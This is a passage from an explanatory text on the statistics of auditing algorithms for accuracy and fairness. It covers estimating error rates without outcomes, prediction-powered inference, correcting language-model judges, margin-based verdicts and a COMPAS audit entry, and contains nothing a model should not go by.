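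A range can still support a firm conclusion. The US Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the whole range is far above 1. In an early version of the study, the difference was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing. Because audits are rare, a small difference in percentage points produces a large ratio, so a report should give both figures.

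### What to check by hand

A small sample of carefully checked cases can replace many of these assumptions. For group B in the first example, checking 200 random cases and counting the algorithm's correct predictions would estimate its true accuracy to within about 4 points. Using the same cases only to estimate r, and then correcting the apparent 78 percent, would give a margin of about 6 points. For group A, whose records are better, the correction would be more precise than the direct count, with a margin of about 3 points instead of 4. But only the direct count is valid if recording errors are related to the algorithm's mistakes.

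A purely random sample may contain very few missed positives from a small group. The auditor can draw extra cases from rare combinations of group, prediction and recorded outcome, then weight the sample to match the proportions in the log.

| What to check | How to check it | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the recorded outcome is right | Compare it with the original files, without looking at the prediction | Calculating accuracy directly, and estimating r for each group |
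| Which way the errors go | Count false "positive" records and false "negative" records separately | Correcting false positive and false negative rates |
| Whether errors follow the predictions | Compare the share of wrong records among correct and incorrect predictions | Deciding whether the formula for random errors applies |
| Whether the outcome measures the right thing | Obtain a more direct measure, such as a medical examination instead of costs, and compare groups at the same score | Finding distortions that the algorithm has learned |
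| Whether the group is right | Ask people how they identify, and note who declines to answer | Measuring errors in the inferred probabilities |
| Whether group errors differ by result | Compare inferred and stated groups separately for missed and caught positives | Estimating ε and ε′ |
| Whether neighbours from different groups get different results | Compare stated groups within the same area | Predicting which way a weighted estimate errs |
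| Whether the checkers agree | Have a second person check some of the same cases independently | Estimating the errors that remain after checking |

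## Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

An auditor who must wait a year for outcomes can estimate accuracy on the day of the predictions if the log holds the algorithm's probabilities. The estimate will be only as reliable as those probabilities.

Suppose an algorithm predicts "repay" for three applicants, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often such applicants repay, the expected share of correct predictions is their average, 77 percent. But if the applicants' true chances of repaying are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, the expected accuracy is only 65 percent. The auditor's estimate is then 12 points too high, and recording more predictions would not reduce this bias.

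### From probabilities to expected counts

NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* explains how the company's open-source monitoring software applies this idea:

1. Take *reference data*, which are past cases with known outcomes that the algorithm did not train on.
2. Split them three times into two parts. Fit a calibration curve to one part, and check on the other whether it brings the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. If it doesn't, keep the original probabilities.
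3. For each new case, take the probability p of the positive outcome. A positive prediction adds p to the expected true positives and 1 − p to the expected false positives. A negative prediction adds 1 − p to the true negatives and p to the false negatives.
4. Calculate accuracy, error rates or any other measure from the expected counts.

The lender's server held repayment probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 for the five applicants in the loan log, and the algorithm predicted default only for the third. The expected counts are 3.0 true positives, 1.0 false positives, 0.7 true negatives and 0.3 false negatives. The estimated accuracy is therefore 3.7 out of 5, or 74 percent, and the estimated false negative rate is 0.3 out of 3.3, or 9 percent. A year later, the actual accuracy was 60 percent and the actual false negative rate was 25 percent, but chance could easily explain these differences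 in a sample of five loans.

If an algorithm predicts whichever of two outcomes it assigns the higher probability, its estimated accuracy can't fall below 50 percent, no matter how bad the algorithm becomes. NannyML points out that an algorithm worse than guessing would not have calibrated probabilities anyway. For algorithms that predict an amount instead of a category, the software trains a second model to predict the size of each error.

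### How well the estimates track accuracy

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the probabilities are calibrated. They also derive an interval for the accuracy of a batch. If the predictions are independent and prediction i has a chance Sᵢ of being right, the number of correct predictions has variance Σ Sᵢ(1 − Sᵢ). For 500 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, this gives an interval of about 87 to 93 percent. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it can be misleading if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

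To test the method, Kivimäki and colleagues generated cases with two input features and a yes-or-no outcome. In one version, a straight line separated the cases where "yes" was more likely from the rest. In the other, "yes" was most likely near a circle. They trained seven kinds of model on 100,000 cases, of which 20 percent were hard to predict, and calibrated the models on another 25,000. They then raised the share of hard cases to 60 percent, without changing how outcomes depended on inputs, and estimated accuracy from batches of 500 cases.

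| Pattern and model | Accuracy with 20% hard cases | Accuracy with 60% hard cases | Average error of the estimate at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, logistic regression | 91.7% | 88.7% | 1.1 points |
| Line, random forest | 90.2% | 86.4% | 2.9 points |
| Circle, XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 point |
| Circle, logistic regression | 80.1% | 51.8% | 26.8 points |

In the last row, the model had become no better than a coin toss, but the auditor would have reported an accuracy of nearly 80 percent.

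Two alternatives to average confidence did not estimate accuracy reliably. The first subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on the reference data, and its error was similar to that of average confidence throughout. The second sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference predictions above it equals the reference accuracy, then takes the share of new predictions above that threshold as its estimate. With calibrated scores, its average error was 4.9 points for the line and 12.6 for the circle, compared with 1.3 and 4.2 for average confidence.

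For average confidence with calibrated scores, the errors in the estimates were almost perfectly correlated with the calibration errors (0.98 for the line and 0.99 for the circle). This is useful to researchers, but an auditor without outcomes can't measure either error.

### Changes that scores can and cannot follow

Two kinds of change can affect accuracy. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but similar cases still have similar outcomes. In a *concept shift*, the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. NannyML states that its method works well under covariate shift, unless the new cases are unlike any the model has seen, but does not work under concept shift.

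The logistic regression result shows that even under covariate shift, average confidence can be a poor estimate of accuracy. Suppose an algorithm gives salaried and self-employed applicants the same 80 percent chance of repaying, when 90 percent of the salaried and 70 percent of the self-employed actually repay. If the groups are equal in size, the score is calibrated overall. If nine in ten of next year's applicants are self-employed, the algorithm's accuracy falls to 72 percent while its average confidence stays at 80. An auditor whose log includes employment type can fix this by calibrating each group separately. Logistic regression had a similar weakness in the circle test, because a straight boundary can't represent a circle and the model gave the same score to quite different cases.

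Concept shift has no such remedy. Suppose a lender's algorithm predicts "repay" for 1,000 applicants, and a recession may have reduced their ability to pay.

| Probability of repaying in the log | Applicants | Would repay without a recession | Would repay in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Accuracy | | 78% | 64% |

The applicants, their inputs and their scores are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer in both. Average confidence gives 78 percent, which is right in one world and 14 points too high in the other. Without an assumption about how outcomes depend on inputs, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The lender might be able to use unemployment figures to infer which world it is in, but the log doesn't contain them.

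Concept shift appears to be common in real tabular data. Kivimäki and colleagues used only artificial data because they could find no real tabular datasets with covariate shift alone. In a recently published benchmark of real tables, every dataset had concept shift.

An auditor who knows a system's scores and overall accuracy may still be unable to answer some questions about it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A hospital might accept the top diagnosis only in the half of cases where the system is most confident, and send the rest to a doctor. It could measure confidence by the top diagnosis's score or by its lead over the runner-up. The paper proves that the scores alone can't show which measure is better.

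The proof also uses two worlds. Let the top score and the lead be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The top diagnosis is right exactly when the lead is above 0.5 in the first world, and exactly when the top score is above 0.5 in the second. Overall accuracy is 50 percent in both. Accepting the half with the largest leads gives 100 percent accuracy in the first world and 50 percent in the second, while accepting the half with the highest top scores gives 50 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second. The hospital sees the same scores in both worlds. This result is narrower than the recession example because it doesn't rule out a method that also uses the patients' records.

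### Comparing several classifiers

An auditor with three algorithms that judge the same cases can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, any two will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 82 percent then implies that a is 90 or 10 percent, and the auditor can usually dismiss the lower figure.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solves the general case, in which the three algorithms have different accuracies on each outcome. The calculation needs only eight counts, one for each possible pattern of answers, and it also leaves two candidate solutions.

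Independence is a strong assumption, because algorithms trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each algorithm is 80 percent accurate, and any two are both wrong in 11 percent of cases instead of the 4 percent that independence implies. They will still agree 82 percent of the time, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that they are 90 percent accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel found that strongly correlated mistakes can make the equations produce impossible answers, which gives the auditor a partial safeguard, since those trios can be discarded. The estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within 1 percentage point of the truth, but even slight correlation remained a problem.

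### Combining a few outcomes with many scores

A few real outcomes can reveal a miscalibrated score, but not every auditor can get them early. A hospital can ask a specialist to check a random sample of diagnoses this week, but a lender can't find out today whether a borrower will repay over the next year. Last year's loans are a reliable guide only if conditions haven't changed since.

Auditors need outcomes most when they estimate gaps between groups. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulates an algorithm whose true positive rate is 5 percentage points higher for one group than for the other. The smaller group makes up 20 percent of cases, and 20 percent of each group are positive. An auditor needs 96,000 outcomes for a 95 percent chance of estimating this gap to within 1 percentage point.

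Their alternative uses the known outcomes to calibrate the scores separately for each group, then estimates accuracy from the calibrated scores of everyone else. A score s becomes

f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c − a·ln s + b·ln(1 − s)))

where a, b and c can differ between groups. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score stays the same. The method is Bayesian, and it assumes that the groups' curves resemble each other to some extent, so that a group with few outcomes can borrow information from the others. It draws many plausible curves for each group and calculates the gap for each draw. The average is the estimate, and the middle 95 percent gives an interval.

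Ji and colleagues prove a limit on the error that a wrong curve can cause:

|expected estimate of the gap − true gap| ≤ d₀ + d₁

Here d₀ and d₁ are the average distances between the fitted and the correct curve in the two groups. If the curves are off by 2 points in one group and 3 in the other, the estimated gap is off by at most 5 points on average. The bound shows how errors in the curves affect the estimated gap, but the auditor can't use it to certify a particular audit because the correct curves are unknown.

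They tested the method on six datasets, using four kinds of model that they trained themselves. The table gives the average error of the estimated gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the combinations of dataset and model.

| Known outcomes | COMPAS data, race, neural network: outcomes only | With scores added | Adult data, gender, random forest: outcomes only | With scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
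| 10 | 31.5 | 4.2 | 17.7 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The large gains with ten outcomes somewhat overstate how well the method works. Ten outcomes give almost no information about a gap, and where the true gap is small, an auditor who always answered "no gap" would also have a small error. The results with 100 outcomes are better evidence.

The bottom right of the table shows the method's main weakness. If the formula for f can't match the true curve, some bias remains however many outcomes the auditor collects, and eventually an estimate from the outcomes alone is more accurate. The bias also affects the intervals. For the gap by race in the Adult data, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 99.9 percent of the time with 10 outcomes but 92.3 percent with 100.

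### Prediction-powered inference

Another method gives up some of that precision to remove the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a cheap measurement f of every case with an expensive, reliable measurement Y of a random few:

estimate = average of f over the unchecked cases − average of (f − Y) over the checked cases

The second term measures how far the cheap measurement is off and subtracts the error. To estimate accuracy, Y is 1 if the algorithm's prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The cheap measurement can be the algorithm's own confidence or the verdict of another program. With n checked and N unchecked cases, the standard error is

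√(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Suppose a hospital's algorithm has classified 10,400 X-rays. An inexpensive program marks every classification as right or wrong, and a specialist checks a random sample of 400.

| | Specialist says right | Specialist says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program says right | 312 | 32 |
| Program says wrong | 8 | 48 |

The program marks 86 percent of this sample as right and the specialist marks 80 percent, so the program's figure is 6 points too high. The program marks 85 percent of the other 10,000 X-rays as right, so the corrected estimate for them is 85 − 6 = 79 percent.

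| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 85% | 0.7 points |
| Specialist only | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered | 79% | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 79.3% | 3.0 points |

The program's own margin is narrow and misleading. The prediction-powered margin is honest, but only about a fifth narrower than the specialist's.

If the program had marked 86 percent of classifications as right at random, the correction would have added noise, and the margin would have grown to 5.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with a tuning factor λ:

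estimate = average of Y over the checked cases + λ · (average of f over the unchecked − average of f over the checked)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the program. The best value depends on how closely f and Y are related. In the example it is 0.73, so the estimate is 80 + 0.73 × (85 − 86) = 79.3 percent. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the tuned formula to automatic measures of text quality to find which ones most reduce the need for human raters.

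The calculation is closely related to the doubly robust estimate for refused loan applicants. Here, though, the auditor chooses the checked cases at random, so they need not assume anything about unrecorded differences. The basic method requires that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population and that the program did not train on the checked ones. To measure a gap between two groups, the auditor can apply the formula to each group and subtract.

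### Language models as judges

The cheap program is increasingly a language model that grades another model's answers. Its raw grades are biased in a predictable way, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and later papers explain. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the true accuracy is a, then

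share marked right = a·q₁ + (1 − a)(1 − q₀)

a = (share marked right + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This extends the earlier correction for wrong records to a judge that makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates. The auditor estimates q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator, known as J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures.

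The table shows the errors that can result if an auditor measures q₁ and q₀ only for group A and reuses those estimates for other groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers that the judge marks right (q₁) | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that the judge marks wrong (q₀) | 70% | 60% |
| Share marked right | 78% | 72% |
| Corrected with group A's rates | 80% | 70% |
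| Corrected with each group's own rates | 80% | 80% |

The shared correction widens a false gap from 6 points to 10. Fiedler found the same effect when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and sharing the correction led to the wrong model being favoured with high confidence. The tuned prediction-powered estimate avoided this problem in simulations because it uses human grades for each model.

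Other recent work tries to model the judge's faults directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and lets them vary between kinds of output. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. On another dataset, where longer answers were better, the method found 52 percent of the top two answers with the correction, down from 58 percent without it. The judge's grades don't show whether length is related to quality in a given dataset.

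Even a perfect correction saves only so much human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with a random sample of human grades, no unbiased method can make each grade worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

grades, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The limit holds however many answers the judge marks. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model it is grading, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human grades.

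A high rate of agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge is useful. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Half its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and each human grade is as informative as 1.8 grades without the judge. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 900 times, but it would save no human grading.

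In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain was often well below two. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The theorem's limit doesn't apply when a judge is more accurate than the model it grades, as newer judges can be. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human grade as useful as up to four.

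That is plausible when checking an answer is easier than producing it. It is much less plausible for loan repayment or rearrest, where the judge would have to predict the same uncertain event substantially better than the algorithm does.

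## Reaching and reporting a verdict

An audit usually has to end in a decision, such as whether a lender may keep using its algorithm. A pass-or-fail verdict can mislead because a small audit may not detect a gap that exists. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses three verdicts instead. The auditor first sets a *decision margin*, the size below which a gap is unimportant, and then compares it with the confidence interval for the gap.

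The table gives three invented audits of the gap in false negative rates between two groups, with a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction.

| Actual positives per group | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 points | Within the margin |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 6.0 to 14.0 points | Beyond the margin |
| 200 | 4 points | −5.0 to 13.0 points | Inconclusive |

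A standard test for a nonzero gap would flag the largest of these audits because its interval excludes zero, even though the gap is too small to matter. The same test would not flag the smallest audit, where the true gap could be 13 points.

The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two products are nearly equivalent, not just that a trial found no difference between them. A company with too little data therefore can't get a "within" verdict. With error rates of about 30 percent and no true gap, it needs about 1,800 actual positives per group for an 80 percent chance of that verdict. If the true gap is 3 points, which is still acceptable, it needs about 8,200.

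### Setting the margin

Ceross and Zhu recommend setting the margin before anyone sees the results, based on what the errors do to each group and on the views of the people affected. Regulations sometimes suggest a figure. Huang and Hooker take a 5 percent price difference from Colorado's draft insurance rules and a minimum ratio of 0.80 from the usual test for adverse impact. The two limits are far apart, since under a ratio of 0.80 one group can pay 25 percent more than the other. Huang and Hooker require a company to meet both.

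Huang and Hooker applied the method to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, and all 34 failed the audit. Drivers in mostly non-white ZIP codes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white ZIP codes with comparable risk. The insurance industry disputes the risk measure, which is an average across insurers, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration rather than a finding about any one company.

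An auditor can reach different verdicts from the same data at different margins. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) found with 90 percent confidence that, among people whom COMPAS rated higher risk, the rate of new arrests was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. That is enough to report a violation at a margin of 1 point, but not at a margin of 3.

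Their bound looks too high. ProPublica's counts reproduce it exactly if one treats the white defendants' rate as known, but that rate comes from only 854 people. Allowing for chance in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points. At 95 percent confidence it falls to 0.6 points, which is below even the 1-point margin. Their file also appears to include the 998 people whom ProPublica added by mistake. Without them, the gap is about 6 points instead of 4.

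### Did updating the model reduce the gap?

An organisation that regularly retrains its model may claim that the updates made it fairer. Ceross and Zhu studied how reliably an audit can check such a claim. In each reporting period, the auditor runs the updated model and the original model on the same new cases, which played no part in training or updating, and measures each model's gap in true positive rates between two groups. The change in disparity is

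D = average over all periods of (|updated model's gap| − |original model's gap|)

A negative D means that updating narrowed the gap on average. Ceross and Zhu did the same for false positive rates.

Suppose the original model has a true positive rate of 50 percent in both groups, and the updated model has 55 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, so the true D is +5 points. The audit has 500 actual positives in the first group and 2,000 in the second. Estimates overstate absolute gaps most when the true gap is small, so the original model's estimated gap averages 1.99 points instead of zero, while the updated model's averages 5.04 points, close to the true 5. The audit therefore subtracts too much, and its estimate of D averages 3.05 points.

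Averaging ten such periods cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to 32 percent of its value for one period. But the average estimate is still wrong, at 3.05, because every period has the same statistical bias.

Having more cases in each period helps. The average estimate is only 0.9 points with 25 actual positives in the smaller group and 100 in the larger, but 1.7 points with 100 and 400. An auditor could also average each model's signed gaps over the ten periods before taking the absolute value. This would raise the average estimate to about 4.4 points in the example with 500 and 2,000, but gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

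A biased estimate can still lead to the right verdict. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 ten-period audits of this example, with a margin of 0.5 points. The usual bootstrap intervals contained the true value of +5 in only 12 percent of the audits. Yet 58 percent of the audits correctly declared an increase, and the rest were inconclusive.

### Two intervals from the same data

Ceross and Zhu also compared ways of turning the same bootstrap samples into an interval. The *percentile* method takes the middle 95 percent of the resampled estimates. The *basic* method flips that interval around the original estimate. If the resampled estimates tend to be higher than the original, this moves the interval down, on the assumption that the original is also higher than the true value.

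Both methods were tested on 20 simulated histories. In each history, an organisation refitted a model three times over ten periods while the link between inputs and outcomes changed for one group. Each history was audited 100 times, with 1,250 cases per period. A third method applied the basic formula to smaller resamples.

| True positive rate, 2,000 audits | Percentile | Basic | Basic, smaller resamples |
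|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% | 78.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 | 508 |
| Incorrect verdicts | 3 | 43 | 64 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 | 1,428 |
| Incorrect share of all definite verdicts | 3.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |

The percentile and basic intervals were computed from the same cases, estimates and resamples, and had the same widths. The basic method gave more than five times as many definite verdicts, so an organisation that wanted a clear answer might well prefer it, but it also gave 43 incorrect verdicts, compared with 3 for the percentile method. Of those 43, 13 were verdicts of a reduction that had not happened.

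In one audit, for example, the estimated change in the gap was −1.9 points. The percentile interval, −3.2 to 1.6, was inconclusive. The basic interval, −5.4 to −0.6, led to a verdict of reduction, although the gap had actually grown by 2.1 points. When Ceross and Zhu used five million resamples instead of 10,000, the basic interval's upper limit was too close to −0.5 to support a verdict.

Neither method is always better. In the earlier example with a true increase of 5 points, the basic intervals contained the true value 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the percentile intervals. The basic intervals also led to the right verdict in 90 percent of audits. A more cautious method guarantees at least 95 percent coverage under the sampling assumptions, but its intervals can be too wide to use. In one audit, it gave an interval of −7.6 to 7.7 points, while the percentile method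 gave −0.6 to 0.9. It seems best to choose the method in advance, after testing it on simulated data with similar group sizes and error rates.

Even a real reduction in the gap may not be an improvement. Ceross and Zhu also used census data to predict who was at work, the positive outcome. Updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points.

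### Analysis choices and fairness scores

The interval is one of many choices that can change a result. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They either compared every racial group separately or compared the largest group with everyone else, and they kept or dropped certain small groups. They also used seven versions of the test data, such as everyone, US citizens only, or residents of San Francisco.

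Their fairness score was the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so it ran from 0 (equal rates) to 1. For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8 percent, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1. One model whose scores varied by a typical amount scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

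Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking". Some of the spread is probably due to chance, because a few of the racial groups were tiny. A group with two or three actual positives can easily have a true positive rate of 0 or 100 percent, which would push the largest difference close to 1. Such small groups also make the score easier to manipulate, because dropping or merging the smallest ones removes the worst figures.

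An auditor can guard against this by naming one main analysis in advance and publishing its results alongside those of the reasonable alternatives. If the audit re-runs the model, the auditor should also specify the numerical settings in advance, since Zhang and Chu found that changing them can reverse a verdict.

### When a gap calls for action

An inconclusive verdict leaves the organisation with a choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule with four possible recommendations:

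- *mitigate*, if the evidence of a serious gap is strong and precise, and comes from enough people
- *collect more data*, if the gap may be serious but the evidence is too thin
- *monitor*, if there is some sign of a problem but not enough to justify either of these
- *take no action*, if there is little sign of a problem

The rule uses the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the interval, and the number of actual positives in the smaller group. In simulations, Fan and Wang compared this rule with one that acts on the observed gap alone. False alarms fell from 37.4 to 3.7 percent and missed cases of bias from 16.1 to 4.8 percent. The average loss from the decisions fell by only 19.2 percent, perhaps because waiting also adds to the loss.

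These error rates call for some caution. In the same comparison, Fan and Wang report that a rule that always intervenes missed 0.46 percent, although such a rule by definition can't miss any bias.

They also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. The number of "mitigate" recommendations fell from 32 to 8, and 20 of the 32 became "collect more data". Nobody knows the right answer in those audits, so the result shows that the rule is more cautious, but not that it is more often right. In simulations where serious bias was rare, the calibrated rule's decisions led to 54.5 percent more loss than the best available rule's, because it waited too long for evidence.

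Tang and colleagues handle the same trade-off with separate tests for certifying a violation and for screening. In a simulation with 26 groups, half of them beyond the margin, their most sensitive screening test found 58 percent of the violations and their certification test 19 percent. But on average, 16 percent of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4 percent of the certification test's. An auditor who gets a screening alert therefore has good reason to collect more data, but weak grounds for a penalty.

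### Combining accuracy and fairness in one number

Some audits go further and combine accuracy and fairness into a single score. Kinney argues that any such score should have the form

overall value = α + Σ w · u(M)

The sum runs over the measures M, such as the Brier score and the equal-opportunity gap. The utility function u gives the value of each possible result on a measure, w is the measure's weight, and α is a constant. Kinney leaves the weights to public and private deliberation, and intends the total only for making comparisons, such as between two algorithms.

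The argument adapts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It considers a set of judges, who each care about only one measure, and two gambles over how an algorithm will turn out. It assumes that if every judge finds the gambles equally good, the two must get the same overall score. The weighted sum follows from this assumption.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve object to premises of this kind because they don't account for some risks. Two gambles might look equally good to every judge beforehand even though only one could produce an extremely unfair algorithm, and it seems reasonable to prefer the one that couldn't. Kinney replies that the objection applies when the judges are real people who could end up badly off, whereas these judges are imaginary. This reply is only partly convincing, because an unfair algorithm misjudges real people.

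Even if the weighted sum is right, the choice of utility function can make the score very sensitive to estimation error. For COMPAS, Kinney uses 1/|M| for every measure. This gives the equal-opportunity gap of 0.145 a utility of 6.90, compared with 2.18 for the Brier score and 1.35 for the logarithmic score. COMPAS would therefore score highest for someone who cared only about equal opportunity, which Kinney admits is strange for an algorithm known for its unfairness. Using ln(1/|M|) for the fairness measure instead reduces its utility to 1.93.

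A small error e in a gap r changes 1/r by about e/r², which is about 48e when r is 0.145. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.02 in either direction.

| Estimated gap | Utility (1/gap) | Range if the gap is off by up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 6.9 | 6.1 to 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14 to 33 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 20 to 100 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 to infinity |

The choice of estimation function matters even more. Excluding the constant forecast, the gap between Black and white defendants ranges from 8.6 to 21.4 points across the conversion tables compared earlier, and the corresponding utilities range from 11.6 down to 4.7.

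The score becomes meaningless when the gap is near zero. A forecast of 50 percent for everyone has no gap, so its utility is infinite, and it beats every useful algorithm as long as fairness has any positive weight. Kinney avoids this by assuming that no measure equals zero, but a nearly constant forecast has almost the same advantage. The estimated gap can also be exactly zero by chance when an auditor counts yes-or-no predictions. The average score over repeated audits is then infinite, and no standard error can describe it.

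The problem comes from the utility function, not from adding up the measures. If the utility were the negative of the gap, an error of 0.02 would change the total by 0.02 times the weight, whatever the size of the gap.

An auditor can also keep accuracy and fairness separate and estimate the probability that one algorithm is better on both. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) gives an example in which one model's estimated accuracy and fairness were both better than another's, but the probability that it was really better on both was only 0.41.

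### An entry for a model report

Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting the target of the audit, the data, the uncertainty, the decision rule and the results for each group. The entry below reports these for the two main claims in the COMPAS dispute, along with what would change each verdict. A new arrest is the positive outcome, and a score of 5 or more counts as higher risk. The 5-point margin is only an illustration, since a real audit would have to set its margin before anyone saw the results.

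| | ProPublica's claim: unequal false positive rates | Northpointe's claim: equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS rated higher risk | Share of people rated higher risk who had a new arrest |
| Target population | People scored before trial in Broward County in 2013 and early 2014 | The same |
| Cases | 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants | About 1,790 Black and 680 white defendants, without the 998 people added by mistake |
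| Estimation function | None, because the measure uses the label. Estimated probabilities would give a gap of 9 to 14 points | None, because the measure uses the label |
| Follow-up window | Two years | Two years |
| Missing outcomes | Arrests outside Florida, and offences that never led to an arrest | The same |
| Result for each group | Black 45%, white 23% | Black 55%, white 49% |
| Difference and 95% interval | 21.4 points (18.2 to 24.5) | About 6 points (2 to 10) |
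| Margin | 5 points either way | 5 points either way |
| Verdict | Beyond the margin | Inconclusive |
| What would change the verdict | It would become inconclusive if about 350 of the 805 Black defendants counted as false positives had reoffended undetected, and no white defendants had | It would become "within the margin" if about 40 of the white defendants rated higher risk had reoffended undetected, and no Black defendants had |
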